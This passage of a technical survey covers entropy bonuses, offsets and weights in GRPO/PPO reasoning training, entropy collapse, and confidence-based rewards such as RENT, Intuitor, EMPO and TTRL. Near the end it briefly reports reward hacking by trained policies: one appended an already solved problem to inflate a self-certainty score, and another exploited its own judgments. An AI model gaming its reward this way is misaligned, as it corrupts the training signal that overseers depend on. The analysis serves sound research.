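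After A in the toy example, the reward contributes 0.16 to the gradient for C's logit, and the entropy bonus contributes $-0.222\tau$. These cancel at $\tau=0.72$, where a policy that writes C 80% of the time is already optimal. In general, the optimal probability of C is $1/(1+e^{-1/\tau})$, which follows from the soft-value formula with a uniform reference policy.

At $\tau=0.1$ this probability is 0.99995, so the bonus has little effect in that case. But if one token earns 1 and the other 149,999 tokens in a vocabulary earn 0, the optimal policy at the same $\tau$ gives the right token a probability of only 13%. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that most tokens in an answer only finish a word or a formula, and that extra randomness there does damage.

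Training runs with an entropy bonus can become unstable. In the GRPO runs in *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), entropy jumped suddenly after step 1,500. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) also saw entropy explode with a direct bonus and collapse without one. They instead put a KL penalty on low-entropy tokens. Another remedy is to adjust the bonus coefficient during training, as one baseline in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) does to keep entropy above a threshold. The threshold can be, for example, the model's entropy before training, which was 0.3657 in that case.

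An entropy term in the loss usually affects only the choice at each position, but if the bonus is part of the reward, earlier tokens also get credit for the entropy that follows them. At $\tau=0.001$, an opening that leads to 1,000 extra tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 earns an extra reward of 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer.

### The entropy offset

The offset adds $\alpha H(s)$ to the advantage, with $H(s)$ detached so that no gradient flows through it. The added amount is the same whichever token the policy samples, so it acts as a baseline with the sign reversed and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The offset therefore encourages neither high nor low entropy on average. An entropy bonus with the same coefficient adds the same average amount to the weights on the log-probability gradients, but it does change the expected gradient.

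This holds only if the offset is not added to the weights of earlier tokens and is the same for successful and failed answers. PPO's clipping can also disturb the cancellation by removing some tokens' gradients and keeping others. Even without these complications, the offset adds noise. At the prompt, where A and B are equally likely, it raises the probability of whichever token the policy happened to sample. Raising either one lowers the entropy, so an offset can make an uncertain policy more certain by chance alone.

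### The entropy weight

A weight $w(s)$ that depends only on the state multiplies the expected gradient at that position. After A, the update still favours C over D, but that position counts for more or less relative to others. With weights proportional to entropy, the first choice in the toy example gets 1.39 times the weight of the second. Because all positions share the same network, the weighting can change the direction of the whole update, though not which token it favours at any single position.

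When the outcome also affects the weight, a simple formula for pass/fail rewards shows what happens. Suppose a token in state $s$ gets a total weight of $g_+$ if the answer succeeds and $g_-$ if it fails. Counting only the choice made at $s$, and treating the group's mean and standard deviation as fixed, the expected gradient is

$$(g_+-g_-)\,\nabla_\theta P(\text{success}\mid s)$$

Only the gap between the two weights, $g_+-g_-$, matters. Adding the same offset to both weights doesn't change the gap, while an entropy weight scales it. If the gap is negative, training pushes the policy toward failure.

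### A capped offset

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who are not the group behind PURE, add this term to the advantage:

$$\psi=\min\Big(\alpha H(s),\ \frac{|A|}{\kappa}\Big)$$

They detach the entropy and set $\kappa=2$, with $\alpha=0.4$ for GRPO and 0.1 for PPO. The cap prevents the added term from reversing the sign of an advantage. $\psi$ would be a plain offset without the cap, but the cap can make the amount added depend on the outcome, because successes and failures in an uneven group have advantages of different sizes.

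The next table shows the effect on a token with an entropy of 1.0 in a GRPO group of eight.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight in a correct answer | Weight in a wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (easy prompt) | +0.38 → +0.57 | −2.65 → −2.25 | 3.02 → 2.81 |
| 4 | +1.00 → +1.40 | −1.00 → −0.60 | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| 1 (hard prompt) | +2.65 → +3.05 | −0.38 → −0.19 | 3.02 → 3.23 |

At this entropy, the term strengthens learning by 7% on the hard prompt and weakens it by 7% on the easy one. In an evenly split group, it has no expected effect at any entropy, because the cap is the same for both outcomes. In the two uneven groups, the term also has no expected effect below an entropy of 0.47, where neither outcome reaches the cap. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of the tokens in a reasoning model's answers had an entropy below 0.672, where the change in the gap is under 3%.

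Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. The next table shows the accuracy of single answers, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

| Model and algorithm | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, GRPO | 33.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5, PPO | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GRPO | 49.3 | 51.1 |

With GRPO on the general model, an entropy bonus averaged 34.3, and it beat the capped offset on AIME 2024 by 16.0% to 12.6%.

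They also measured Pass@K, the share of problems that at least one of $K$ answers solves. On AIME 2025 with 256 answers, PPO's score rose from 43.3% to 56.7%, a gain of four problems out of 30, which put it above the untrained model's 50.0%. On AIME 2024, the same method reached 50.0%, below the untrained model's 66.7%, so it did not generally restore the variety that training had removed.

The cap probably does not explain these gains. With PPO's smaller $\alpha$, a token with an entropy of 1.0 reaches the cap only if the absolute value of its advantage is below 0.2, yet PPO improved more than GRPO. The gains may instead come from clipping, which had many chances to break the cancellation because each batch of rollouts was used for 16 updates. The noise from the offset may also have made the policy more certain, which would fit its entropy at step 2,000 (0.17 with the term, 0.34 without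 it). Some of the improvement may be chance, since the comparisons do not include repeated training runs.

Runs that remove the cap or shuffle the offsets among positions would help to separate these explanations. In *Taming the Thinker*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of entropy term on another 7-billion-parameter model and found no gain. The model averaged 69.3% over 12 mathematics benchmarks with the term and 69.6% with DAPO alone, although they trained on only 2,500 problems.

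### Training only on uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems. Slightly more than half had an entropy below 0.01. Tokens with high entropy were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. Lowering the sampling temperature only at the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it at all the others.

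They then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, keeping the gradient only for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. This amounts to giving each token a weight of 1 or 0 based on its entropy. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks with 16 answers per problem.

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% | Mean answer length, all tokens | Mean answer length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
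| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The 32-billion-parameter model improved most, from 45.6% to 56.7% on AIME 2025. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse than training it on all tokens.

The gradient explains part of this result. If a choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.01, the less likely token has a probability of about 0.0013. The gradient of the success probability is the difference in value between the tokens times $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0013 here and 0.25 for an even choice. A nearly certain position therefore contributes almost 200 times less for the same difference in value. Dropping such positions loses little and removes the occasional large update from sampling a very unlikely token. The result could therefore hold even if entropy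 did not identify the tokens that decide success.

Later tests on smaller models found modest gains. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared high-entropy selection with GRPO on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the average scores rose by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 points. This is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who saw little improvement at 8 billion parameters and suggested that small models cannot use the extra exploration. But answers also became longer in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear how much of the larger models' gain came from writing more.

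### Entropy collapse

A policy normally becomes more certain as it learns to solve problems. In entropy collapse, it becomes so certain that it hardly ever tries alternatives. If A's probability in the toy example fell to 0.01, only 7.7% of groups of eight would contain a rollout that starts with A. The expected gradient for A would be 0.006 instead of 0.15, so the policy would take a long time to learn that A is better.

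*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, explains the change in entropy with a covariance. If an update changes each token's logit by $\Delta z(a)$, then for small updates

$$\Delta H(s)\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big(\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),\ \Delta z(a)\big)$$

Raising a token's logit lowers the entropy if the token is already likely and increases it if the token is unlikely. In the toy example, adding 0.1 to C's logit makes success more likely after both A and B, but it lowers the entropy by 0.022 after A and raises it by 0.022 after B.

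Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the formula on 44 intervals between checkpoints. It predicted the direction of the change in 42 of them, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. The formula is useful for finding the few tokens that reduce entropy most. Clip-Cov sets the gradient to zero for some tokens with a large covariance between log-probability and advantage, while KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on such tokens. Both methods affect very few tokens. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists a fraction of 0.02% for KL-Cov.

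PPO's clipping limits also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raises entropy and removing the lower one reduces it. The upper limit restricts increases in a token's probability, and the lower limit restricts decreases. In the GRPO runs by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, entropy was 0.34 with an upper limit of 0.28 but fell to 0.03 with an upper limit of 0.2.

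Entropy collapse harms some abilities more than others. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms, with one run per setting. GTPO, a GRPO variant meant to stabilize training, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training.

| Model | Method | MATH-500, one greedy answer | MATH-500, at least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
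| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 48.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 36.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 |

GTPO did nearly as well as GRPO with one answer per problem, but it solved fewer problems when each had 64 answers per problem. High entropy did not guarantee accuracy either. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy but ended with some of the lowest entropy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower.

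Yu and colleagues also compared answers to the same questions and found that wrong answers had higher average entropy than correct ones in all 12 trained models. In 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval excluded equality. Raising average entropy can therefore preserve confusion in failed answers. An estimator such as POISE's probe can still use entropy to estimate how likely a prompt is to be solved, without rewarding uncertainty.

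### Entropy combined with distance from the reference policy

Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, weight tokens by entropy and by how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. They measure this deviation $d$ with the squared Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1, and divide the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, to get $\tilde H$. In successful answers, a token's score is $s_t=d_t\tilde H_t$. Its weight in an answer of $T$ tokens is

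$$w_t=T\,\frac{e^{s_t/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.5}}$$

so the weights average 1. The idea is that an uncertain token at which the policy has departed from the reference marks a useful discovery, while a confident departure may be a hallucination. In failed answers, the score is $(1-d_t)\tilde H_t$, which shifts the blame to uncertain tokens where the policy stayed close to the reference.

The weights are always positive, so they don't change the sign of the group advantage. But the sum in the denominator includes later tokens, so the weight depends on more than the state and the outcome. A token that tends to lead to high-scoring continuations can lose weight for that reason alone.

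In an experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, Zhang and colleagues changed only the source of the weights.

| Source of the weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 36.0 | 18.0 |
| Random weights with the same variance | 36.0 | 18.0 |
| Entropy alone | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| Deviation alone | 40.0 | 21.0 |
| Extra weight for the top 20% by entropy | 41.0 | 22.0 |
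| Entropy times deviation (TIDE) | 43.0 | 24.0 |

The random weights are a control that rules out the possibility that any unequal weighting would help. The differences among the informative weights are small, given that each contest has only 30 problems. With a 32-billion-parameter model, TIDE reached 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO and 56% for FIPO, another method that changes token weights. On six other benchmarks, TIDE led FIPO by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

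TIDE's printed formula does not produce the weights in the paper's examples. One token has a deviation of 0.81 and a normalized entropy of 0.62, so its score is 0.50 and its weight can be at most 2.7, but the paper gives 6.4. The reported entropies are also surprisingly high. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an ordinary entropy of 0.672 becomes 0.056 after normalization, whereas the paper gives averages of 0.41 to 0.47. With normalized entropies near 0.056, the formula would make nearly all weights almost equal, so anyone who reimplements TIDE should check the weights before training.

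Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether such scores identify important tokens. To label pivotal tokens among the 412,000 in 500 successful answers, they had a language model judge which steps mattered and separately replaced tokens to check whether the outcome changed. TIDE's score separated pivotal tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for deviation alone and 0.62 for attention weights. They did not report an AUROC for entropy alone, so the contribution of each factor is unclear.

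Replacement tests are also biased towards entropy, because resampling a nearly certain token usually returns the same token, which cannot change the outcome. A fairer test would estimate the success rate after several different next tokens at each position, as VinePPO does, and compare the spread of these values with entropy among positions that are equally uncertain. A pivotal token is also not necessarily a good one, since both A and B strongly affect the outcome in the toy example.

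### Entropy conditioned on correctness

Conditional entropy shaping, the method of Wei, Sun and colleagues, subtracts $0.4H$ from the advantage of selected tokens in correct answers and adds $0.4H$ in wrong ones. It selects the tokens with the highest entropy in each answer. The share selected is 1% multiplied by the group's success rate in correct answers, and 1% multiplied by the failure rate in wrong ones. If three of four answers are correct, the method selects 0.75% of the tokens in each correct answer and 0.25% in the wrong one.

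Unlike Cheng, Huang and colleagues, they let the gradient flow through $H$, which directly lowers entropy at selected tokens in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. If a state's success probability is $p$ and the token is equally likely to be selected in correct and wrong answers, the average contribution before any policy reuse is $0.4(1-2p)\nabla_\theta H$. In the toy example, this is $-0.24\nabla_\theta H$ after A and $+0.24\nabla_\theta H$ after B. The outcome thus adds information that entropy lacks, making the policy more certain where it usually succeeds and less certain where it usually fails.

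The change to the advantage itself has a less desirable effect, because it shrinks the gap between successes and failures and can reverse it. In an evenly split group, the gap falls from 2 to $2-0.8H$. Wei, Sun and colleagues measure the entropy $H$ in bits, so the gap becomes negative above 2.5 bits, or 1.73 nats. At 3 bits, a selected token gets an advantage of −0.2 in a correct answer and +0.2 in a wrong one. Entropies this high are plausible among the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens, and the method has no cap to prevent the reversal.

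An ablation supports this distinction. The next table gives averages over 12 mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 69.6 | 2,376 |
| Conditional shaping without the gradient through $H$ | 69.4 | 2,539 |
| Conditional shaping with a fixed share of tokens | 69.5 | 2,462 |
| Full method | 72.1 | 1,965 |

Without the gradient through $H$, only the change in the advantage remains, and the benefit disappears. The full method also improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 52.5% to 56.2%. Results varied by benchmark, with a gain of 9.1 points on one set of middle-school problems and a loss of 5.8 on Minerva Math. Accuracy did not clearly rise during training with either DAPO or the full method, so the evidence that the method shortens answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning.

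### Credit for low-entropy segments

Chen, Li and colleagues object that entropy methods neglect the long, nearly certain passages that make up most of an answer. Such a passage can repeat a sound calculation or a habitual mistake. Their method, LESS (Low-Entropy Segment Shaping), finds segments of at least five consecutive low-entropy tokens and checks which other answers in the group contain the same segment. If a segment appears only in correct answers, its tokens' advantage is multiplied by the share of correct answers that contain it. If it appears only in wrong answers, the advantage is multiplied by the share of wrong answers that contain it. Tokens in segments found in both get zero advantage, while high-entropy tokens keep the full advantage.

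Suppose four of eight answers are correct. A calculation that appears in all four and nowhere else keeps its full advantage of +1, but one that appears in a single correct answer gets only +0.25. The factor is never above 1, so the method leaves the useful segments unchanged and weakens the others, although Chen, Li and colleagues describe it as amplifying the useful ones.

| Model | GRPO | Top 20% by entropy | KL-Cov | LESS |
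|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.8 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 40.9 | 42.9 |

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Chen, Li and colleagues also found that LESS raised the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy from 13.4% to 21.2% when they counted only the worst of 32 answers per problem.

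LESS compares outcomes with and without a segment, which is closer to credit assignment than entropy alone. But its rule for shared segments discards a lot of information. If A in the toy example were such a segment, it would appear in both a success and a failure in 56% of groups of eight and get zero advantage, even though the policy succeeds four times as often after A as after B. A softer rule could compare the success rate of answers containing the segment with the group's average.

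### What to log

Average entropy alone is a poor warning sign, because it can fall when the policy learns and rise when the policy's output becomes less coherent. It also depends on the sampling temperature and the base of the logarithm, so thresholds from other papers rarely carry over.

| Quantity | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Entropy of correct and wrong answers to the same prompts | Wrong answers become as certain as correct ones |
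| Low and high percentiles of token entropy | Entropy rises at tokens that used to be nearly certain |
| Accuracy of one answer, and of the best of many | The first rises while the second falls |
| Share of groups in which every answer fails | It rises along with average answer length |
| Share of answers that reach the length limit or lack a final answer | It jumps within a few hundred steps |
| Gap between token weights in correct and wrong answers, by entropy | It shrinks toward zero or turns negative |

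In Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run, the MATH-500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, a failure that average entropy would not have explained. Meanwhile, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates then had no difference in rewards and no token that Clip-Cov would act on, so the policy had almost no signal to help it recover.

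A slow decline in entropy can be healthy. *What Broke & Why* reports an agent run with Clip-Cov in which entropy drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy on simple questions improved. If entropy falls slowly and the best of many sampled answers stays as accurate, there is no reason to add a bonus. If truncated answers and groups in which every answer fails both become more common, it is safer to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint than to raise the entropy coefficient, since more randomness would make a correct, finished answer even less likely.

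## Using the model's own confidence as the reward

The entropy terms described so far adjust a reward that comes from outside the policy. Some methods drop the outside reward and score each answer by how certain the policy is of it. They need only questions, with no correct answers, reward model or critic. They also carry a larger risk than a poor baseline does, because they reward confident mistakes. A poor baseline makes the gradient noisier but doesn't change the goal of training.

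### Four measures of confidence

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low token entropy. Their method, RENT, gives an answer of $T$ tokens the reward

$$r=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(s_t)$$

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty. For each token, it takes the KL divergence of the policy's next-token probabilities from a distribution $U$ that gives every token in the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ equal probability, then averages over the answer:

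$$r=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)=-\frac{1}{T|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\,\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\big)$$

Self-certainty and entropy can disagree. Suppose a vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, and every implausible token has a probability of $10^{-12}$. Self-certainty is about 15.7 whether the policy puts nearly all the probability on one token or splits it evenly between two, while entropy is about 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Self-certainty mostly measures how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

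The other two methods compare final answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) introduces EMPO, which sorts a group of $G$ rollouts into clusters whose final answers mean the same. If cluster $c$ holds a share $p(c)$ of the group, the semantic entropy is $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, and each rollout's reward is its cluster's share. EMPO clusters mathematical answers by pattern matching and uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether two free-form answers agree. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that ends in the group's most common answer and 0 to the rest. All four methods then compute advantages with GRPO's group normalization.

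In the toy example, RENT gives all four rollouts a reward of −0.60, because the policy is equally uncertain after A and after B. Self-certainty is also the same for all four, so every advantage is zero under either reward. Both rewards depend on the states a rollout passes through, and GRPO treats them as constants when it computes the gradient. They therefore favour tokens that lead to predictable text, such as repetition. Rewarding the average log-probability of the sampled tokens would depend directly on which tokens were chosen, but it would reinforce B then D, a failure, just as much as A then C.

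### From four answers to advantages

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and four rollouts end in 12, 12, 12 and 15. EMPO's rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.217. The three correct rollouts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, the same values an automatic check would give.

| Final answers (12 is correct) | EMPO rewards | EMPO advantages | Advantages with an automatic check |
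|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 15 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 15, 15, 15, 12 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 15, 15, 12, 18 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| 15, 15, 18, 21 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When the most popular answer is wrong, as in the second row, every advantage has the wrong sign. EMPO reduces this risk by skipping prompts with very high or very low semantic entropy, but the first two rows both have an entropy of 0.56, so the filter either keeps both or skips both.

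TTRL gives the same advantages as EMPO in all four rows, but the two differ in larger groups. If eight answers split into clusters of four, three and one, TTRL gives the largest cluster +1 and both others −1, while EMPO gives +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to majority voting because it discards everything about the distribution except the most common answer.

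Zuo and colleagues explain why wrong votes do less harm than one might expect. On the AIME 2024 contest, the untrained model's vote was correct on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong answers differed from the one that won the vote and so correctly received 0. But only about 13% of the model's individual answers were correct, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The most common answer averaged 16.6% of the votes. At that share, GRPO gives each winning answer an advantage of +2.24, so when the vote is wrong, the wrongly rewarded answers get the largest weights.

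### Reported gains

The next table compares scores before and after training. The last column gives the score after GRPO training with correct answers, where the papers report one for the same setup.

| Method and model | Training questions | Test | Before | After | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The test questions | Average of four benchmarks | 31.1 | 54.9 | – |
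| EMPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20,000 in mathematics | Average of five benchmarks | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 18,000 in many subjects | MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 in mathematics | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 in mathematics | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

TTRL trains on the benchmark's own questions without access to the answers. It samples 64 rollouts per question for the majority vote and trains on 32 of them. Accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science benchmark GPQA. On every benchmark tested, a single answer from the trained model was on average more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote over 64 answers, so the policy did more than learn to reproduce its initial votes.

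Intuitor improved the model's programming score in runs that included no programming training, but the improvement depended on the KL penalty. The model scored 15.3% with a coefficient of 0.005, but slightly below the untrained model with 0.0001 or no penalty. The paper's text gives the default coefficient as 0.005 and its settings table gives 0.0005, so it is worth trying both when reproducing the result.

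Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several rewards on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They too trained on the test questions, except for GSM8K. The averages below come from their scores on five benchmarks.

| Reward | All five benchmarks | Without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | 60.1 |
| Correct format only | 52.8 | 62.1 |
| Random 0 or 1 | 52.8 | 62.1 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 55.5 | 64.4 |
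| Majority vote (TTRL) | 55.9 | 65.6 |
| Negative entropy (RENT) | 57.7 | 65.4 |

RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems. Rewarding format alone produces a third of RENT's improvement over the untrained model. Random rewards did no damage in RENT's experiments, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments they severely degraded the 3-billion-parameter base model.

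### Why the gains come early

Much of the early improvement comes from learning to finish an answer and format it properly. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen base models with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, in some cases below its starting level. For Qwen2.5-3B, they also counted correct answers on MATH-500 separately from correctly formatted ones.

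| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

By step 20, the model scored 28 more points without solving any more problems. (For step 40, the paper gives 235 right answers in any format, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

Other results fit this explanation. EMPO raised the general Qwen2.5-7B model from 15.9% to 28.8% on GPQA, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer. On MMLU-Pro, showing the untrained model five worked examples raised its score from 32.1% to 46.8%, most of the way to EMPO's 50.1%. A lack of mathematical knowledge would not explain why, in Zuo and colleagues' tests, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty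 (36.3%). Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and TTRL cut them to 624 while raising accuracy to 71.2%.

Instruction-tuned models have less to gain from confidence rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty. Mixtures with at most 15% of the tuned model improved clearly, but the 20% mixture and the fully tuned model hardly improved. The researchers attribute the difference to initial entropy, which was 0.81 for the base model and 0.38 for the tuned one. However, RENT did improve tuned models, so this limit does not always hold.

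### Why they reverse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe training on internal rewards as sharpening, which means making the policy more certain of what it already prefers. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers agree with the majority. With majority voting and a KL penalty toward the current policy, the optimal update gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

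Suppose 40% of the answers agree on a wrong result, 30% are correct and the rest are scattered. With $\beta=1$, four such updates raise the wrong answer's share to 97% and reduce the correct answer's share to 1.3%. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a correct one falls from 94% to 10%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up giving only the initial majority answer, provided the majority answer never changes and each update strengthens it enough.

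In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct for only three problems. For the other 22, it made the model more certain of its existing answer, whether right or wrong.

Training on problems where the model preferred a wrong answer still corrected its answers to two problems outside the training set. These were favourable test cases, because training directly on those two problems had also turned their answers from wrong to right. Even so, the result suggests that TTRL can improve on its initial votes by strengthening a habit on one problem, such as finishing the calculation, that changes the majority answer on another.

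On a set of about 17,000 problems, training with majority voting as the reward at first matched or beat training with correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. He et al. tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five internal rewards, and nearly every run eventually declined. With the most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

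The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, and in Zhao and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain the decline as overconfidence. As training lowered entropy, high-entropy words such as "but" and "wait" became less frequent, falling from 0.054 to 0.034 in 80 steps for Qwen3-1.7B. The model then tends to settle on its first idea without reconsidering it. He and colleagues disagree with them about what initial entropy predicts, having found that base models had higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. The findings can both be true, since a base model has more formatting errors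 to correct early on but less reliable preferences to sharpen afterwards.

### Stopping early, small training sets and checked answers

Training can stop before the model collapses, but the internal reward does not show when to stop, because it keeps rising as accuracy falls. He et al. propose recording the step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards are right. Across seven models, a later collapse was associated with a larger gain from ordinary training on correct answers, and finding the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The paper describes the measure as requiring no labels, but identifying which rewards are right requires the correct answers. The practical way to decide when to stop is to test the model on a small set of problems with known answers, kept out of training.

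Small training sets are also safer. In runs of 600 steps, majority voting stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was also half as large with 32 problems as with 512. Even when nearly all the votes on a set of 32 were wrong, accuracy improved on two contests outside the set. These results support TTRL's original use, adapting a model to a few dozen test questions, but not training on an ever-growing stream of unlabelled questions.

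Measuring self-certainty with the current policy, rather than a frozen copy of the initial model, prevented one kind of exploitation in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. With the frozen copy, the policy learned by about step 100 to raise its score by appending an already solved problem to its answer. The current policy can still be confident in wrong answers, however, and self-certainty was among the rewards that declined in He and colleagues' longer runs.

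Confidence rewards and checked answers work better in sequence than at the same time. When Zhao and colleagues averaged Intuitor's advantages with those from checked answers, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% for GRPO alone. This may be because the two sets of advantages can cancel. In the example with three wrong answers and one right one, averaging EMPO's advantages with those from the check gives exactly zero for every rollout, so the policy gets no correction where it needs it most. One pass through the data with Intuitor followed by one with GRPO reached 67.2%, while two passes with GRPO reached 64.4%. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), Qwen3-8B did best on mathematics when it trained on relevant tasks from an existing collection before switching to majority voting on the test questions.

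Several methods try to catch cases where the most common answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before they count as the consensus. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often it has recently changed, and intervenes when the correct answer seems to be disappearing.

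He and colleagues consider it more promising to reward something that is easier to check than to produce. They trained two Qwen3 base models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value, and had the model itself judge whether each expression was right. This worked much better than an entropy reward. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. He and colleagues class this reward as external, although the judge is still the model. The reward worked with only one of two judging prompts for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, but with both for the instruction-tuned version. A program could check these expressions without a judging prompt.

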